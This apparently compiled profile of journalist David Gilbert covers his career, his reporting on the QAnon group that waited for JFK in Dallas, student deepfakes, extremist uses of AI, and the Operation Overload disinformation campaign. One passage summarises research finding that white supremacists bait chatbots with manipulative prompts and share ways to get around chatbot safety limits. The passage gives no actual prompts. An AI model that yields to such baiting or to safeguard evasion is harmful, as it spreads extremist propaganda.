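# David Gilbert: reporter on extremism, conspiracy movements and disinformation

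## Career: from technology news to extremism and disinformation

David Gilbert is a journalist based in Ireland who covers extremism and disinformation (false or misleading information spread to deceive) for WIRED, the American technology magazine. He began on Irish newspapers, then spent years in London reporting technology news such as product launches, phone reviews and hacking. In September 2016 he joined VICE, an American media company, where he came to specialise in online conspiracy movements. He moved to WIRED in 2023, and his subjects there have included fakes and propaganda made with AI.

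### Technology reporting

Gilbert has a bachelor's degree from University College Cork. According to Comparitech's *David Gilbert*, a short biography on a consumer technology site, he worked for three years on national and regional papers in Ireland, then moved to London to become news editor of Trusted Reviews, a British site that tests electronics. He held that post for two years. Trusted Reviews' author page, *David Gilbert*, lists his camera, computing and mobile reviews from 2011 to 2016, including reviews of a pen that stores handwriting digitally and a budget backpack. Those dates run well into his next job, so they probably show when the reviews appeared, not how long he was on staff.

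Gilbert next worked at the International Business Times, an online business news outlet. He was technology editor of its UK edition for more than three and a half years and then European technology editor. He won Digital Writer of the Year at the Online Media Awards in 2013.

He published often there, mostly about gadgets. One page of IBTimes UK's archive *More From David Gilbert* lists thirty articles from a twenty-day period, 21 May to 9 June 2015. He explained how to watch the opening of Apple's developer conference, live-blogged it, and explained how to download the software Apple had just announced. He also reviewed a Dell laptop and a Garmin satnav, rounded up the week's best smartphone deals, and reported that a woman who claimed to own the sun could take eBay to court for blocking her sales of plots on it.

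About a fifth of the thirty are about hacking, leaks or surveillance, and are closer to his later work. One reported that details of 3.9 million users of the dating site Adult FriendFinder had leaked onto the dark web. Another covered the return to Twitter of Hector Monsegur, a member of the hacker collective Anonymous who had become an FBI informant, and the anger it caused among his former allies. An exclusive on mSpy, a company that sells phone-monitoring software, drew on the account of the hacker who stole its customer data. The hacker said that the servers were completely unprotected and that the company had known of the leak for two months. A reporter on stories like these has to deal with people who hide their names and judge material that somebody has put online for a purpose.

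### VICE and WIRED

Gilbert started at VICE two months before the 2016 American presidential election. Pizzagate emerged that autumn. It was the false conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring out of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. Believers claimed to find code words for the abuse in the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. In December 2016 one believer, Edgar Welch, drove from North Carolina and fired a gun inside the restaurant. Gilbert has since recalled covering the story at the time, early in his years at VICE.

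QAnon emerged in 2017 among people who followed anonymous posts signed "Q" on the message board 4chan. Its believers hold that Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of child abusers. Gilbert covered the movement for VICE, including a group of believers who gathered in Dallas expecting John F. Kennedy to return.

Other technology reporters made a similar move in these years. Kevin Roose, who covered the internet and social media for The New York Times, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that the Christchurch shooting drew him deeper into reporting on extremism. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in the New Zealand city and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook.

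By the spring of 2023 Gilbert was a senior reporter at VICE covering "the internet, disinformation and conspiracy theories", according to *Interview • David Gilbert* (2023), an 18 April episode of the British podcast Some Dare Call It Conspiracy. Its hosts, Brent Lee and Neil Sanders, are both former conspiracy believers. The trade site Talking Biz News later announced that WIRED had hired him "to cover extremism and disinformation", starting the following Monday. The notice is undated, but he appeared on New York public radio as a WIRED reporter on 12 October, in WNYC's *Disinformation on Israel-Hamas War* (2023), so he changed jobs between 18 April and 12 October.

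Katie Drummond became WIRED's global editorial director in 2023 and, as AP reported, set up a team to cover where technology and politics meet ahead of the presidential election. In 2025 the magazine became widely known for its reporting on Elon Musk's drive to cut the federal workforce through the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. Gilbert contributed to that reporting. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s show notes for an interview with the WIRED editor Tim Marchman list him second in a long byline for "Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'". The notes also list two other DOGE stories, which do not carry his name.

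### What the beat consists of

Misinformation is any false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intent to deceive. One person can invent a claim to deceive others, and within a day thousands may repeat it because they believe it. A reporter can usually show that a claim is false, but showing that somebody knew it was false is harder. Much of the work consists of tracing a story back to whoever started it and asking what they stood to gain.

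Disinformation reporters also cover extremism because many extremist movements recruit with false stories. One example is the "great replacement", a racist conspiracy theory that governments are deliberately replacing native populations with immigrants. Fact-checkers and media-literacy groups also work on such stories, and a partly EU-funded network of fourteen hubs brings them together. One hub, EDMO Ireland (2023), published a briefing on disinformation in Ireland that January.

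Gilbert gave his fullest public account of how he works in a March 2026 interview with Micah Loewinger of the public radio programme *On the Media*. WNYC published the transcript as *Hegseth's Pentagon Axed a Program Meant to Save Civilian Lives*. Loewinger asked how Trump's supporters were reacting to the war with Iran and to the Epstein files, the three million or more documents that the US Justice Department had released about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gilbert compared what right-wing outlets published with what their audience wrote "below the line", in comments on articles, replies on X and posts on right-wing message boards. The outlets' coverage of the war was favourable to the president, and Gilbert thought Fox News would happily never have mentioned Epstein again. The commenters saw both the war and the handling of the files as broken promises, since Trump had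 pledged in 2024 to end foreign wars and release the files.

Reading comments in this way shows how people connect things but not how many do, because the people who post are the ones who care most. Loewinger cited a survey in which 52% of American voters, and a quarter of Republicans, believed that Trump had launched the war at least partly to draw attention away from the files. In another he cited, by Marquette Law School, 49% of people who relied on conservative television had heard "a lot" about Epstein, compared with 75% of those who relied on other channels. Gilbert's claim was about anger among Trump's voters, which neither poll measured. He admitted that, after a decade of tracking these communities, he was surprised by how little the files had hurt Trump. He attributed this to Trump declaring himself exonerated, which he said was enough for many supporters.

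He did expect trouble, though, saying that the anger was "simmering" and that it would not take much for it to boil over. Six weeks later he was back on the programme to discuss a backlash among Trump's followers against the president's recent posts. The episode, WNYC's *Grab Your Tin Foil Hat for The Onion's Takeover of Infowars*, also covered an AI-generated picture that seemed to show Trump as Jesus Christ. By then Gilbert was seeing more anger in right-wing media spaces. That fits his forecast, although both assessments were his own and drew on the same spaces.

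Much of the March interview was about why more evidence settles so little. Pizzagate had come back because the word "pizza" occurs in the Epstein documents. Gilbert answered that some of any three million documents would mention pizza, no matter whose they were. Even so, the congresswoman Lauren Boebert put the theory to Hillary Clinton in a deposition, and Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, gave it a whole show with the conspiracy theorist Ian Carroll. Carroll can fit almost any fact into his version. One of Welch's bullets hit a computer in the pizzeria, and to Carroll this suggests that somebody sent Welch there to wreck a real investigation. When police shot Welch dead years later, believers counted that as proof of a cover-up too.

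QAnon's followers behaved differently. Gilbert, who has long covered them, said that in many cases they have higher standards of evidence than Carlson or Carroll. The binders of supposed Epstein material that Attorney General Pam Bondi handed out in 2025 did not fool them. But they are also suspicious of genuine documents. When the files showed that Epstein had once met the founder of 4chan, the board where QAnon began, some believers found the connection too neat and wondered what it was meant to hide.

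Gilbert attributes such groups' survival after every disappointment to social ties. Members have spent years talking to one another every day, and the group backs them when their families will not. "These people don't want their communities to disappear," he told Loewinger. His explanation rests on long observation as a reporter rather than on a study, and it doesn't explain why other people leave, as the two hosts of *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* did. It does explain why people who reject weak evidence for their belief still hold it, which simple gullibility cannot explain.

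### American politics from Ireland

Coffee with Journalist's podcast episode *David Gilbert, WIRED* (March 2025) presents Gilbert's location in Ireland as both an advantage and a difficulty in covering American politics. The advantages probably include some distance from the parties, and he can read most of his source material as easily in Ireland as in Washington. However, reading comments and posts is a poor substitute for meeting people, and his subjects' working day starts at least five hours after his.

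Gilbert's reporting on America sometimes overlaps with events in Ireland. On 23 November 2023, after a man stabbed several people, including young children, outside a Dublin school, rioters burned vehicles and looted shops in the city centre. Nine days later, Gilbert explained the American interest in the riots in an interview on the Irish station Newstalk, which Kindregan (2023) wrote up in *Dublin Riots*. He focused on Keith O'Brien, a man from Roscommon who goes by Keith Woods online. Gilbert said O'Brien had built a large following with antisemitic content on Telegram and, over a couple of years, had made online friends with prominent figures on the American far right, including Nick Fuentes, the leader of the America First movement. He added that O'Brien had also got to know Elon Musk.

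According to Gilbert, Musk wanted to comment on the riots and turned to O'Brien for information. O'Brien said the government had brought the violence on itself by ignoring warnings about immigration. Musk posted about it, the fighter Conor McGregor joined in, and paid-for "blue checkmark" accounts on X spread it to a large American audience. Gilbert said that Musk "knows nothing" about Ireland and that the Americans were interested because of their own argument over immigration, which Fuentes and others were presenting as the greatest threat to the United States. The Dublin riots gave them new images to use. Gilbert also saw ideas moving from America to Ireland, where the far right had recently taken up the replacement theory. Over the previous six months, protests and violence around direct provision centres, which house asylum seekers, had increased sharply.

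Others can check the order of posts on X. It is harder to establish how much Musk relied on O'Brien, and Kindregan's article depends on Gilbert's word for it. Later reporting has supported the wider pattern. In 2026 The Irish Times described American conspiracy theorists using footage of Irish fuel protests to tell stories of a "European civil war", or to recast the marches as anti-migrant. The Americans were amplifying something that already existed, since the paper also reported that Ireland by then had a thriving disinformation scene of its own, whose influencers were sharing videos almost before the protests had started.

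Broadcasters on both sides of the Atlantic use him as an explainer. The Big Tech Show's *From eating dogs to relatable Russians*, an Irish podcast episode from before the 2024 American election, had him on the scale of disinformation in the campaign and whether it had reached Europe. His appearances on New York's WNYC before 2026, most of them in the list WNYC's *David Gilbert*, follow the news closely:

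- 12 October 2023: false reports about the Israel–Hamas war on X, and the European Union's ultimatum to Musk
- 29 March 2024: conspiracy theories about Boeing, and the duller reasons for the company's troubles
- 15 July 2024: the attempt to assassinate Trump at a campaign rally

### The New York Young Republican Club

Around the end of May 2025, the New York Young Republican Club attacked Gilbert's reporting. The most likely trigger was a WIRED story on "remigration", though the only evidence for this is the timing and the club's own interest in the subject. Remigration is a far-right programme of sending immigrants, and in many versions their descendants, back to their countries of origin. The New Republic's account of the WIRED story noted that Trump had used the word in his 2024 campaign. The first Remigration Summit had just taken place in Milan.

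Two weeks earlier, on 17 May, the New York Young Republican Club had endorsed remigration in its statement *Repeat After Us* (2025), calling it "a necessary policy and a compelling ideal" and asking readers to report people to the American immigration authorities. The club wrote as a supporter of the summit rather than its host, sending "warmest regards" to the organisers, whom it described as political and activist groups from across Europe.

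A document from the following December contradicts that. DeSmog's *Group Linked to Hungary's Orban Co-organises Young Republican Gala* (2025) quotes a printed programme for the club's gala, which listed the club as a co-organiser of the summit, a role that was not public in May. If the programme is accurate, the club had a stake in anything a reporter wrote about Milan.

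## The QAnon group that waited for John F. Kennedy in Dallas

On 2 November 2021, hundreds of people gathered in Dealey Plaza in Dallas, where President John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, to see him return. They came because of predictions by Michael Protzman, a QAnon influencer whose followers called him Negative48. Gilbert, then at VICE, covered the group into the following summer, relying heavily on members' relatives.

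Protzman, who was 58, had run a demolition company in Washington state. His Telegram channel grew from about 1,700 members in March 2021 to more than 105,000 that November, according to VICE News' *Meet the Antisemitic QAnon Leader Who Led Followers to Dallas*. He used it to make predictions, deny the Holocaust and promote antisemitic films.

On the day of the gathering, VICE News' *Hundreds of QAnon Fans Are Going to Texas to See JFK Return* reported his promise that Kennedy would reappear with his wife Jacqueline and their son John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in a plane crash in 1999. The elder Kennedy would hand power to Trump, with the son as vice-president, travel around for seven days and then die. A rival QAnon channel with more than twice as many followers expected the son to become president and Trump to become one of seven kings. The anonymous "Q" had rejected all such stories, answering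 no in December 2018 when asked whether the younger Kennedy was alive, according to the Dallas Observer's *It's Nearly Thanksgiving, but the QAnon Group Is Still Waiting for JFK*.

### Turning words into numbers

Protzman supported his predictions with a version of gematria, a Jewish practice that gives every Hebrew letter a number and looks for meaning in words with equal totals. He used the English alphabet, with A as 1 and Z as 26. In *Waiting For JFK* (2023), a CNN documentary by the correspondent Donie O'Sullivan, Protzman uses this method to explain his nickname, Negative48. The letters of "evil" add up to 48 (5 + 22 + 9 + 12), so the nickname means "negative evil".

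He then linked any words and dates that had the same total. When O'Sullivan confronted him in a Dallas hotel, he recited a string of things that come to 115:

| Word, phrase or date | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trump JFK | 88 + 27 | 115 |
| Law and order | 36 + 19 + 60 | 115 |
| Resolute | 18 + 5 + 19 + 15 + 12 + 21 + 20 + 5 | 115 |
| 22 November 1963, the assassination | 11 + 22 + 19 + 63 | 115 |

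"Resolute" is the name of the president's desk in the White House. The younger Kennedy hid under it as a child and Trump later worked at it, so Protzman concluded Trump was signalling that he was hiding Kennedy.

The sums are right, but such matches are easy to find. Most short English phrases come to between 50 and 200, so many thousands of them share about 150 totals. One follower, Pamela Raspino Eskine, told O'Sullivan that she had 1,700 notes of her calculations. If each note held one phrase, she would have about eleven for each total on average. She worked out "Donie" for him, got 47, the same as "John", and took this as a sign of a connection with God. With so many phrases, many coincidences are to be expected, though another follower, Carolyn Byrd, said it was "mathematically impossible" for there to be so many.

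Protzman also changed the rules as he went. He split 1963 into 19 and 63, though he could just as well have added the four digits separately, and another time he turned 1,087 into 187 because "zero means nothing". The idea that a dead man would return on a certain day came from a story he told alongside the numbers, in which the Kennedys descend from Jesus and Mary Magdalene, and not from the totals themselves. The arithmetic could support almost any story, including whatever he needed after a prediction failed.

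### After the prediction failed

Heavy rain fell on Dealey Plaza that Tuesday, and by the afternoon people were giving up and walking back to their hotels. Protzman and many of his followers went on to a Rolling Stones concert. He later told them that the younger Kennedy, Elvis Presley, Prince and Michael Jackson had returned after all and had been on stage, disguised as the band.

Most of the crowd went home. The next evening, one follower wrote in a group chat that Dallas had been "a great success". When another asked whether they were putting too much faith in Protzman, the others rebuked her for her "lack of faith", according to VICE News' *The QAnon Followers Who Went to Dallas to See JFK*. Up to a hundred people stayed in the city, and Protzman gave them 22 November as the next date, then 3 December. He called his followers back for 11 June 2022, and when Kennedy again failed to appear,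 he moved the date to 24 June.

Mike Rothschild, who wrote the QAnon book *The Storm Is Upon Us*, thought that the longer people stayed, the harder it became to leave. In *Fringe QAnon Group Remains in Dallas Awaiting JFK Jr.'s Arrival*, a Dallas Morning News report in The Chronicle, he asked what people who had waited for weeks could say to their families when they got home. Admitting a mistake becomes more embarrassing the more a person has lost by it. The group also gave members company and things to do, including roll calls and gematria study in a hotel conference room they called the Ark, and trips to Trump's rallies.

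### How Gilbert covered the group

VICE's website shows no reporter's name on most of its articles about Protzman, but other evidence connects Gilbert to some of them. His name is at the foot of VICE News' *The QAnon-JFK Cult Is Pivoting to Crypto*, from June 2022. Raw Story's *Dallas QAnon leader demanding followers shun their families* names him as the reporter of VICE News' *The JFK QAnon Cult in Dallas Is Somehow Getting Weirder*, from February 2022. That article follows up on a family first covered in VICE News' unsigned *Mom Who Joined the QAnon JFK Cult in Dallas Left Her Family*, so he probably wrote both. VICE News' *The QAnon JFK Cult in Dallas Is Tearing Families Apart*, from November 2021, is also unsigned. It has the same subject and method as his signed work, but that does not prove he wrote it.

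Gilbert was already interviewing believers' relatives before the Dallas gathering. In March 2021, Boing Boing's *QAnon "tearing families apart"* recommended his VICE News piece *How QAnon Is Tearing Families Apart*, in which a woman in Chicago described her husband's path from September 11 videos on YouTube to QAnon. More than half of the believers whose families he spoke to did not call themselves QAnon supporters, though they repeated its theories word for word. A reporter who looked only for declared supporters would miss these people, whom their families recognized as believers. That July, *I'm a Parkland Shooting Survivor* (Gilbert, 2021) told the story of a student whose father accused him every day of helping to fake the school shooting he had survived.

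Protzman's group also posted a lot about itself online. VICE News quoted its Telegram chats, followers' videos of meetings, and Protzman's hours-long audio broadcasts. In November 2021 a participant in one of his video calls said that "we have to experience that physical death". Researchers who followed the group were alarmed and sent information to the FBI. When asked about it, Protzman said that nobody was talking about death, he had not used those words himself, and VICE had misunderstood. The recording confirms what the participant said, but not whether anyone planned to act on it.

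No reporter could listen to all of this, and Gilbert had help from an open-source researcher who goes by Karma and had tracked the group from the beginning. Open-source researchers work from material that anyone can find, such as public posts and videos. In *Waiting for JFK*, an episode of the podcast VICE News Reports, Gilbert told the stories of people caught up in the movement, including some still in Dallas, and the producers thanked Karma for helping with the research. She also helped families get their relatives back, which gave her unusual access to those families but meant she was not a neutral observer. She said Protzman had caused "irreparable damage".

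VICE News tried to reach Protzman by phone, text, WhatsApp and email for its first profile of him, but he did not respond. When he replied later that month, he insulted the media and did not answer the questions. The Dallas police said they saw no significant reason for concern. The FBI's Dallas office said it could not open an investigation based only on speech protected by the US Constitution. VICE printed both replies, although they contrast with the fears that relatives expressed in the same article.

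### Families and money

Katy Garner, a nurse from Arkansas, told VICE News that her sister had become obsessed with QAnon over about three months after the 2020 election. Her sister, also a nurse, had then left her husband and three children to go to Dallas. "We are in mourning," Garner said. According to Garner, her sister had given the group about $200,000, and its members were monitoring her calls and messages and forcing her to drink a hydrogen peroxide solution to ward off COVID-19.

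A woman whom VICE News called Patricia left her husband of 32 years. Her daughter, "Laura", found journals full of messages that Patricia believed came from the younger Kennedy, with a farewell on the covers that read like a suicide note. Her relatives won emergency guardianship on 2 December 2021 and placed her in a psychiatric institution. The December article described her as rescued. In February, Gilbert reported that she had left the institution after two weeks and that another member had driven her back to Dallas. She had written to her husband that she was "very happy to be giving everything up" for God.

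Patricia had spent almost nothing, and her daughter did not think money was the point. Money mattered more to Protzman, who had been living in his car before he went to Dallas and afterwards lived on his followers' donations. He encouraged people to buy Iraqi dinars and Vietnamese dong, on the theory that a "great financial reset" would soon make each dinar and dong worth a dollar. Buyers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement on the website he recommended. In June 2022 he told followers without money not to come to Dallas, and the group taught those who did come to invest in a cryptocurrency network. "Linda" learned of the classes in a phone call with her mother, who had just arrived there. When Linda asked whether she had seen Jesus, her mother called her a satanist and hung up.

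The group also split over money. VICE News' *The JFK QAnon Cult Is Heading Back to Dallas* reported that Protzman had expelled Shelly Mullinax, an early follower, because she refused to give him more money. Mullinax joined a breakaway faction, the Scooby-Doo Crew, which toured in a van painted like the one in the cartoon. She still believed in Protzman and thought the expulsion was a ploy to expose frauds among the others.

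### What the relatives could know

Relatives are good witnesses to what happened at home. Garner knew what her sister had been like before, when she left, and what she wrote to their parents. Laura had the journals and gave VICE News her mother's letter, so there is evidence in Patricia's own words about her decision to leave. But Garner had not been inside the hotel. Her claims about the drink and the monitored calls must have come from her sister or somebody else, and VICE News attributed them to her with "according to Garner". The article cites no bank record for the $200,000. The Dallas Observer's article adds little confirmation because the paper contacted the same witness.

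The story of the drink shows how a claim can seem more certain as it is repeated. In December 2021, AlterNet's *New report says Dallas QAnon cultists are drinking 'industrial disinfectant'* linked a claim about a "chemical cocktail" to the Leek family of Delaware, whose mother was in Dallas. In early 2022, a Religion Dispatches commentary cited "a credible report" that members were drinking an industrial bleach mixture from a punch bowl, and compared the group with Jonestown, where more than 900 people died. When Gilbert repeated the story in February, he attributed it to one member's family. The two families may have described something real, but nobody who drank the mixture confirmed it in any of these accounts.

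The families who speak to reporters are the ones in distress, since relatives of someone who went home after three days in Dallas rarely have a story to tell. Reporters who met the followers found a less frightening scene. The Dallas Morning News described about two dozen of them in a hotel lobby as cheerful and "effusively kind" to one another and to strangers. In the same article, Rothschild called the group "undeniably a cult" but said it had shown no propensity for violence. In the Dallas Observer's *QAnon Cultists Are Still in Downtown Dallas Weeks Later*, a couple in their thirties described happily giving up a business and an apartment in Mexico City. These accounts don't disprove coercion, since people under pressure can look happy, especially in front of a reporter.

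A family's account can also overstate Protzman's role. In the Dallas Observer's *This Family Believes Their Loved One's in Dallas with the QAnon Cult*, Sean Leek said that arguments with his mother over conspiracy theories began in 2018. His uncle had confronted her a year earlier. Protzman gave her a group to join, but the rift in the family had begun well before he had a following.

CNN's documentary supports much of what VICE's witnesses said, and draws on more kinds of evidence. Eskine said on camera that she had left her family for 16 months and missed grandchildren's birthdays. Erica Vigrass said her brother cut her off for eight weeks. The mother of Klaus Richter, a Marine veteran who travelled with the group, said he had to get away from the others to talk to her on the phone, which fits Garner's claim about monitoring. A woman from the group posed as Richter's daughter and made medical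 decisions for him while he was dying in an Alabama hospital after a car crash in April 2022. His family gave CNN the medical records.

The two accounts differ on Protzman himself. VICE News compared him to "many grifters". His mother, Colleen, told CNN that he had voted twice for Barack Obama, began by worrying about his savings, and lost his business and his family as his beliefs took over. She thought he believed what he preached. In O'Sullivan's *Her son was an accused cult leader*, she also says that nobody forced his followers to go to Dallas, though she accepted that he had become complicit. She is a relative too, with her own reasons to see him kindly, and he could have believed his prophecies while still living off the people who shared them.

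VICE's estimates of the crowd also changed. In November 2021 it wrote that videos showed several hundred people at most. By June 2022 it put the crowd at more than 1,000, without explaining the change. The first figure is safer because it is based on footage and CNN also counted hundreds.

### Protzman's death

Protzman crashed a dirt bike on a motocross track in Minnesota on 23 June 2023 and died on 30 June, aged 60. VICE News' *The Leader of the JFK-QAnon Cult Is Dead* broke the news. The state health department confirmed the death, and VICE News obtained a medical examiner's report that attributed it to "multiple blunt force injuries".

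Several families told VICE News that their relatives dismissed Protzman's death as fake. The administrator of one Telegram channel removed every post about it, pending "absolute verification". Mullinax decided that only an evil version of Protzman had died and that the good one, John F. Kennedy Jr. in a mask, was still alive. Another follower announced that she was taking over.

His mother had hidden her face in her first interview with CNN because she still hoped he would come home. Now she let the network show her face so that his followers would believe he was dead. Karma expected them to drift to other influencers. CNN reported that by that November the followers had been to some Trump rallies but seemed to be spending most of their time at home.

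## AI-made fakes and propaganda: a school, extremist groups and a pro-Russia campaign

In March 2023, VICE News reported on three students at Carmel High School, north of New York City, who had posted deepfakes on TikTok. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The story has no byline, but VICE asked anyone with information to write to Gilbert, so he probably reported it.

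### The Carmel deepfakes

One video appeared to show John Piscitella, the principal of nearby George Fischer Middle School, shouting racist slurs about Black students, hoping someone would shoot them and saying he was bringing his machine gun to school. Best Life, drawing on The Washington Post, described the 37-second tirade as a male voice laid over a video of him. A second video imitated a member of the county sheriff's office making racist threats. Other videos showed a shooting game set in an animated version of the school.

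The school authorities learned of the videos on 12 February and, according to Best Life, wrote to parents the next day. On 15 February the school board issued a statement about "fake, inappropriate videos created using artificial intelligence". The board condemned the racism in the videos and said it would deal with the students under its code of conduct, but it would not say how. According to Mahoning Matters' *Racist, ominous video of principal was really student-made deepfake, NY school says*, the sheriff, Kevin McConville, told a local newspaper that the students' actions were not criminal and that he did not consider them a hate crime.

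Most parents had not seen the full videos before they disappeared from TikTok, and many did not know the videos threatened Black students. Arthur Schwartz, a lawyer for parents who planned to sue, told VICE that the district had given "no notice" of a terrorist threat. He said it should have closed the school, explained the threat to parents and added security. The district had told parents something within a day, but the parts of its statement that VICE quoted describe impersonation and do not mention guns or who was targeted.

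Officials and parents disagreed about whether a faked video of someone making a threat still counts as a threat. Once officials knew the videos were fake, they could be confident that Piscitella was not planning a shooting. But they could not conclude the same about the students, who had chosen to make videos about shooting Black children at a school in their own district. The parents had good reason to ask about that risk. Norma Perera, who attended a public meeting, said the sheriff's officers there could not explain why the videos were not a crime.

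VICE also found a similar case in the neighbouring Mahopac district, where a student had typed threats to shoot up the school in a Snapchat group chat. The superintendent told parents that same Sunday. Police judged the threat not credible, but the sheriff's office sent extra officers to the school on Monday. The typed threat led to a quicker and fuller response than the videos had, although Mahopac's officials had just seen Carmel's parents protest.

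AI made the Carmel story national news, but much of the parents' complaint concerned older problems. Several described decades of racism in the local schools, and Perera said the meeting had brought back memories of attacks on her own children. The superintendent later promised better communication and an anonymous system for students to report concerns.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the developer of the students' software as unknown. Its two news reports on the case are not independent, because one is VICE's and the other cites VICE. Education Week (2024) compared Carmel with a later fake in Baltimore County, Maryland, an audio clip of a principal that people shared more than 27,000 times. Callers threatened him and his family, and others demanded his removal. The Carmel fakes did Piscitella less damage of that kind, probably because the district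 publicly called them fake within three days.

### White supremacists and generative AI

Extremist groups, the core of Gilbert's beat, were also taking up generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), an American group that monitors extremists, collected examples from January 2023 to May 2024. Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024), in *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence*, describe several kinds:

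- **Images:** antisemitic caricatures of politicians, mock posters for animated films, and heroic pictures of SS soldiers
- **Translations:** speeches by Hitler, Goebbels and Mussolini, sometimes with the speaker's lips matched to the new language
- **Video:** Hitler dancing in front of a stadium crowd, modelled on footage of a rap concert
- **Voices:** a racist parody of a nature documentary with an imitation of David Attenborough's narration
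- **Songs:** a call for violence against Black people in an imitation of Taylor Swift's voice

Most of this is familiar propaganda that AI has made easier to produce. Translation may make the most practical difference, because it lets extremists reach people who do not speak their language. The MEMRI researchers expect video to become the greatest security threat as the technology improves.

In one of their examples, an Irish neo-Nazi channel posted an AI-made picture of Elon Musk as an Orthodox Jew and accused him of favouring Jewish accounts and banning activists on X. Gilbert had described Musk turning to an Irish far-right influencer for information during the Dublin riots, but others on the Irish far right did not see him as an ally.

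Stalinsky and colleagues write of a "wholesale adoption" of AI by extremists and say that neo-Nazis have used it "very effectively". Their public summary gives examples of extremists using AI, which cannot show how common the practice is, and it gives no audience figures to show that the neo-Nazi material was effective. They also quote the neo-Nazi writer James Mason, who praised propaganda videos that reached thousands "at essentially no cost". Mason said this in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, about the internet and computers in general, which had already made propaganda cheap before AI reduced the cost further.

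MEMRI has also reported that some extremists discuss using AI to plan attacks, the finding it considers most troubling. These discussions are worth monitoring, but they are much weaker evidence of danger than an actual plan would be.

*AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025), a study for the research network GNET (Global Network on Extremism and Technology), found a good deal of hostility to AI in white supremacist Telegram channels. It sorted 850 posts by how they used AI or what they said about it. Some posts fit more than one category, so there were 1,077 instances. Of these, 375 (35%) expressed pessimism about AI and 91 (8%) expressed optimism.

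The pessimists had different worries:

| Worry | Instances | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens humanity | 199 | Governments will use it for surveillance |
| AI threatens white people or the movement | 114 | Chatbots have a liberal bias, and image generators "erase" white people |
| A secret group controls AI | 62 | A global elite or Jews are behind it |

Allchorn had earlier searched 18 public Telegram channels for far-right discussion of AI in *Global far-right extremist exploitation of artificial intelligence and alt-tech*. Dean cites Allchorn's conclusion that this discussion was "largely negative".

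Dean argues that white supremacists can distrust AI and still use it because they object to other people's use of it, above all by governments and large technology companies. They combine distrust and use in a practice Dean calls "baiting". A user asks an AI tool a manipulative question, hoping for an answer that looks biased against white people, and posts a screenshot as proof. Some of these posts drew thousands of interactions on Telegram, and many included the exact wording of the question so that others could repeat the trick. Dean counted 121 instances of people sharing such knowledge, including 46 about getting around chatbots' safety limits.

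The difference between the two studies comes partly from how they chose their material. MEMRI looked for extremists' uses of AI, so it naturally found many. Dean also counted opinions, but only in channels that were already posting about AI. According to GNET (2025), Dean searched Telegram for the words "white" and "Nazi", found further channels through the first ones, and kept 38 that mentioned AI. An automated tool then collected their posts from January 2018 to mid-April 2024. Neither study therefore shows what share of white supremacists use AI. Both also stop in the spring of 2024, and AI-made video in particular has improved a great deal since.

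### Operation Overload

In 2025 Gilbert wrote for WIRED about Operation Overload, a pro-Russia influence operation. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by or for a state, to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Operation Overload has been running since 2023 and has several names because different researchers found it. As Recorded Future (2024) recounts, Agence France-Presse and the research collective Antibot4Navalny exposed it in January 2024 as "Matryoshka", after the Russian nesting dolls. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, named it Operation Overload that June. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679.

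The operators make a short video or image containing a false claim and add the logo of a real news organisation, such as the BBC or Euronews. They spread it through Telegram channels and accounts on X and other platforms. Then they tag journalists and fact-checkers in posts, or email them to ask whether the story is true. The name "Overload" refers to the apparent aim of using up their time. A fact-check can also help the operators by showing the claim to readers who would not otherwise have seen it.

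The operation emails newsrooms, so researchers could study it by collecting those emails. More than 20 media organisations helped gather over 200 of them for the first report, according to EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group. The researchers then obtained a much larger dataset, and CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) put the total at around 71,000 emails, sent to nearly 250 organisations between January and September 2024.

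The third report, which CheckFirst produced with Reset Tech, came out in June 2025 and focused on the growing use of AI. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, since September 2024 the researchers had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 different pieces of false content (about two new pieces a day), which misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. CheckFirst described an "alarming surge" in volume and complexity.

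These figures are not a simple before-and-after comparison of the operation's use of AI. The email totals were collected in different ways, so the fall from 71,000 to 700 does not mean that the operators sent fewer. The operation also did not adopt AI on a single date. It was already promoting an AI-made film that impersonated Tom Cruise, *Olympics Has Fallen*, before the Paris Olympics in the summer of 2024.

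More recent counts suggest that output has stayed high. The German research centre CeMAS tracked the operation before the state and local elections of September 2026, and *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) reports 141 different videos about those elections in two months, with false claims about 53 politicians. That is again more than two videos a day, this time on German elections alone. But AI was only part of the production. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) estimates that about 40% of the videos in the German campaign used AI voiceovers.

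In some videos, the operators took a real clip of a celebrity from Cameo, a service that sells personal video messages, then switched to stock footage while an AI-made imitation of the celebrity's voice continued. They used a manipulated clip of the actor James Marsters in a campaign against weapons for Ukraine and later reused it to call for the division of Germany.

It is less clear who runs the operation. Meyer writes that researchers at Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency suspect a link to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that conduct influence campaigns for the presidential administration. The evidence includes shared tactics and distribution networks, and a Telegram channel that appears in a leaked presentation. A Spanish post in the German campaign also mistakenly abbreviated the name of Germany's Free Democratic Party as "SvDP",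 which makes sense only in Russian. This is good evidence that the authors speak Russian, but it does not identify their employer. That August, DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported that nobody had yet established a definitive link to the Russian state.

### Output and reach

AI makes videos cheaper to produce, but operators still have to get real people to watch them. The clearest evidence that Operation Overload has struggled to do so comes from *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London. ISD identified roughly 300 of the operation's accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok that were active between April and June 2025.

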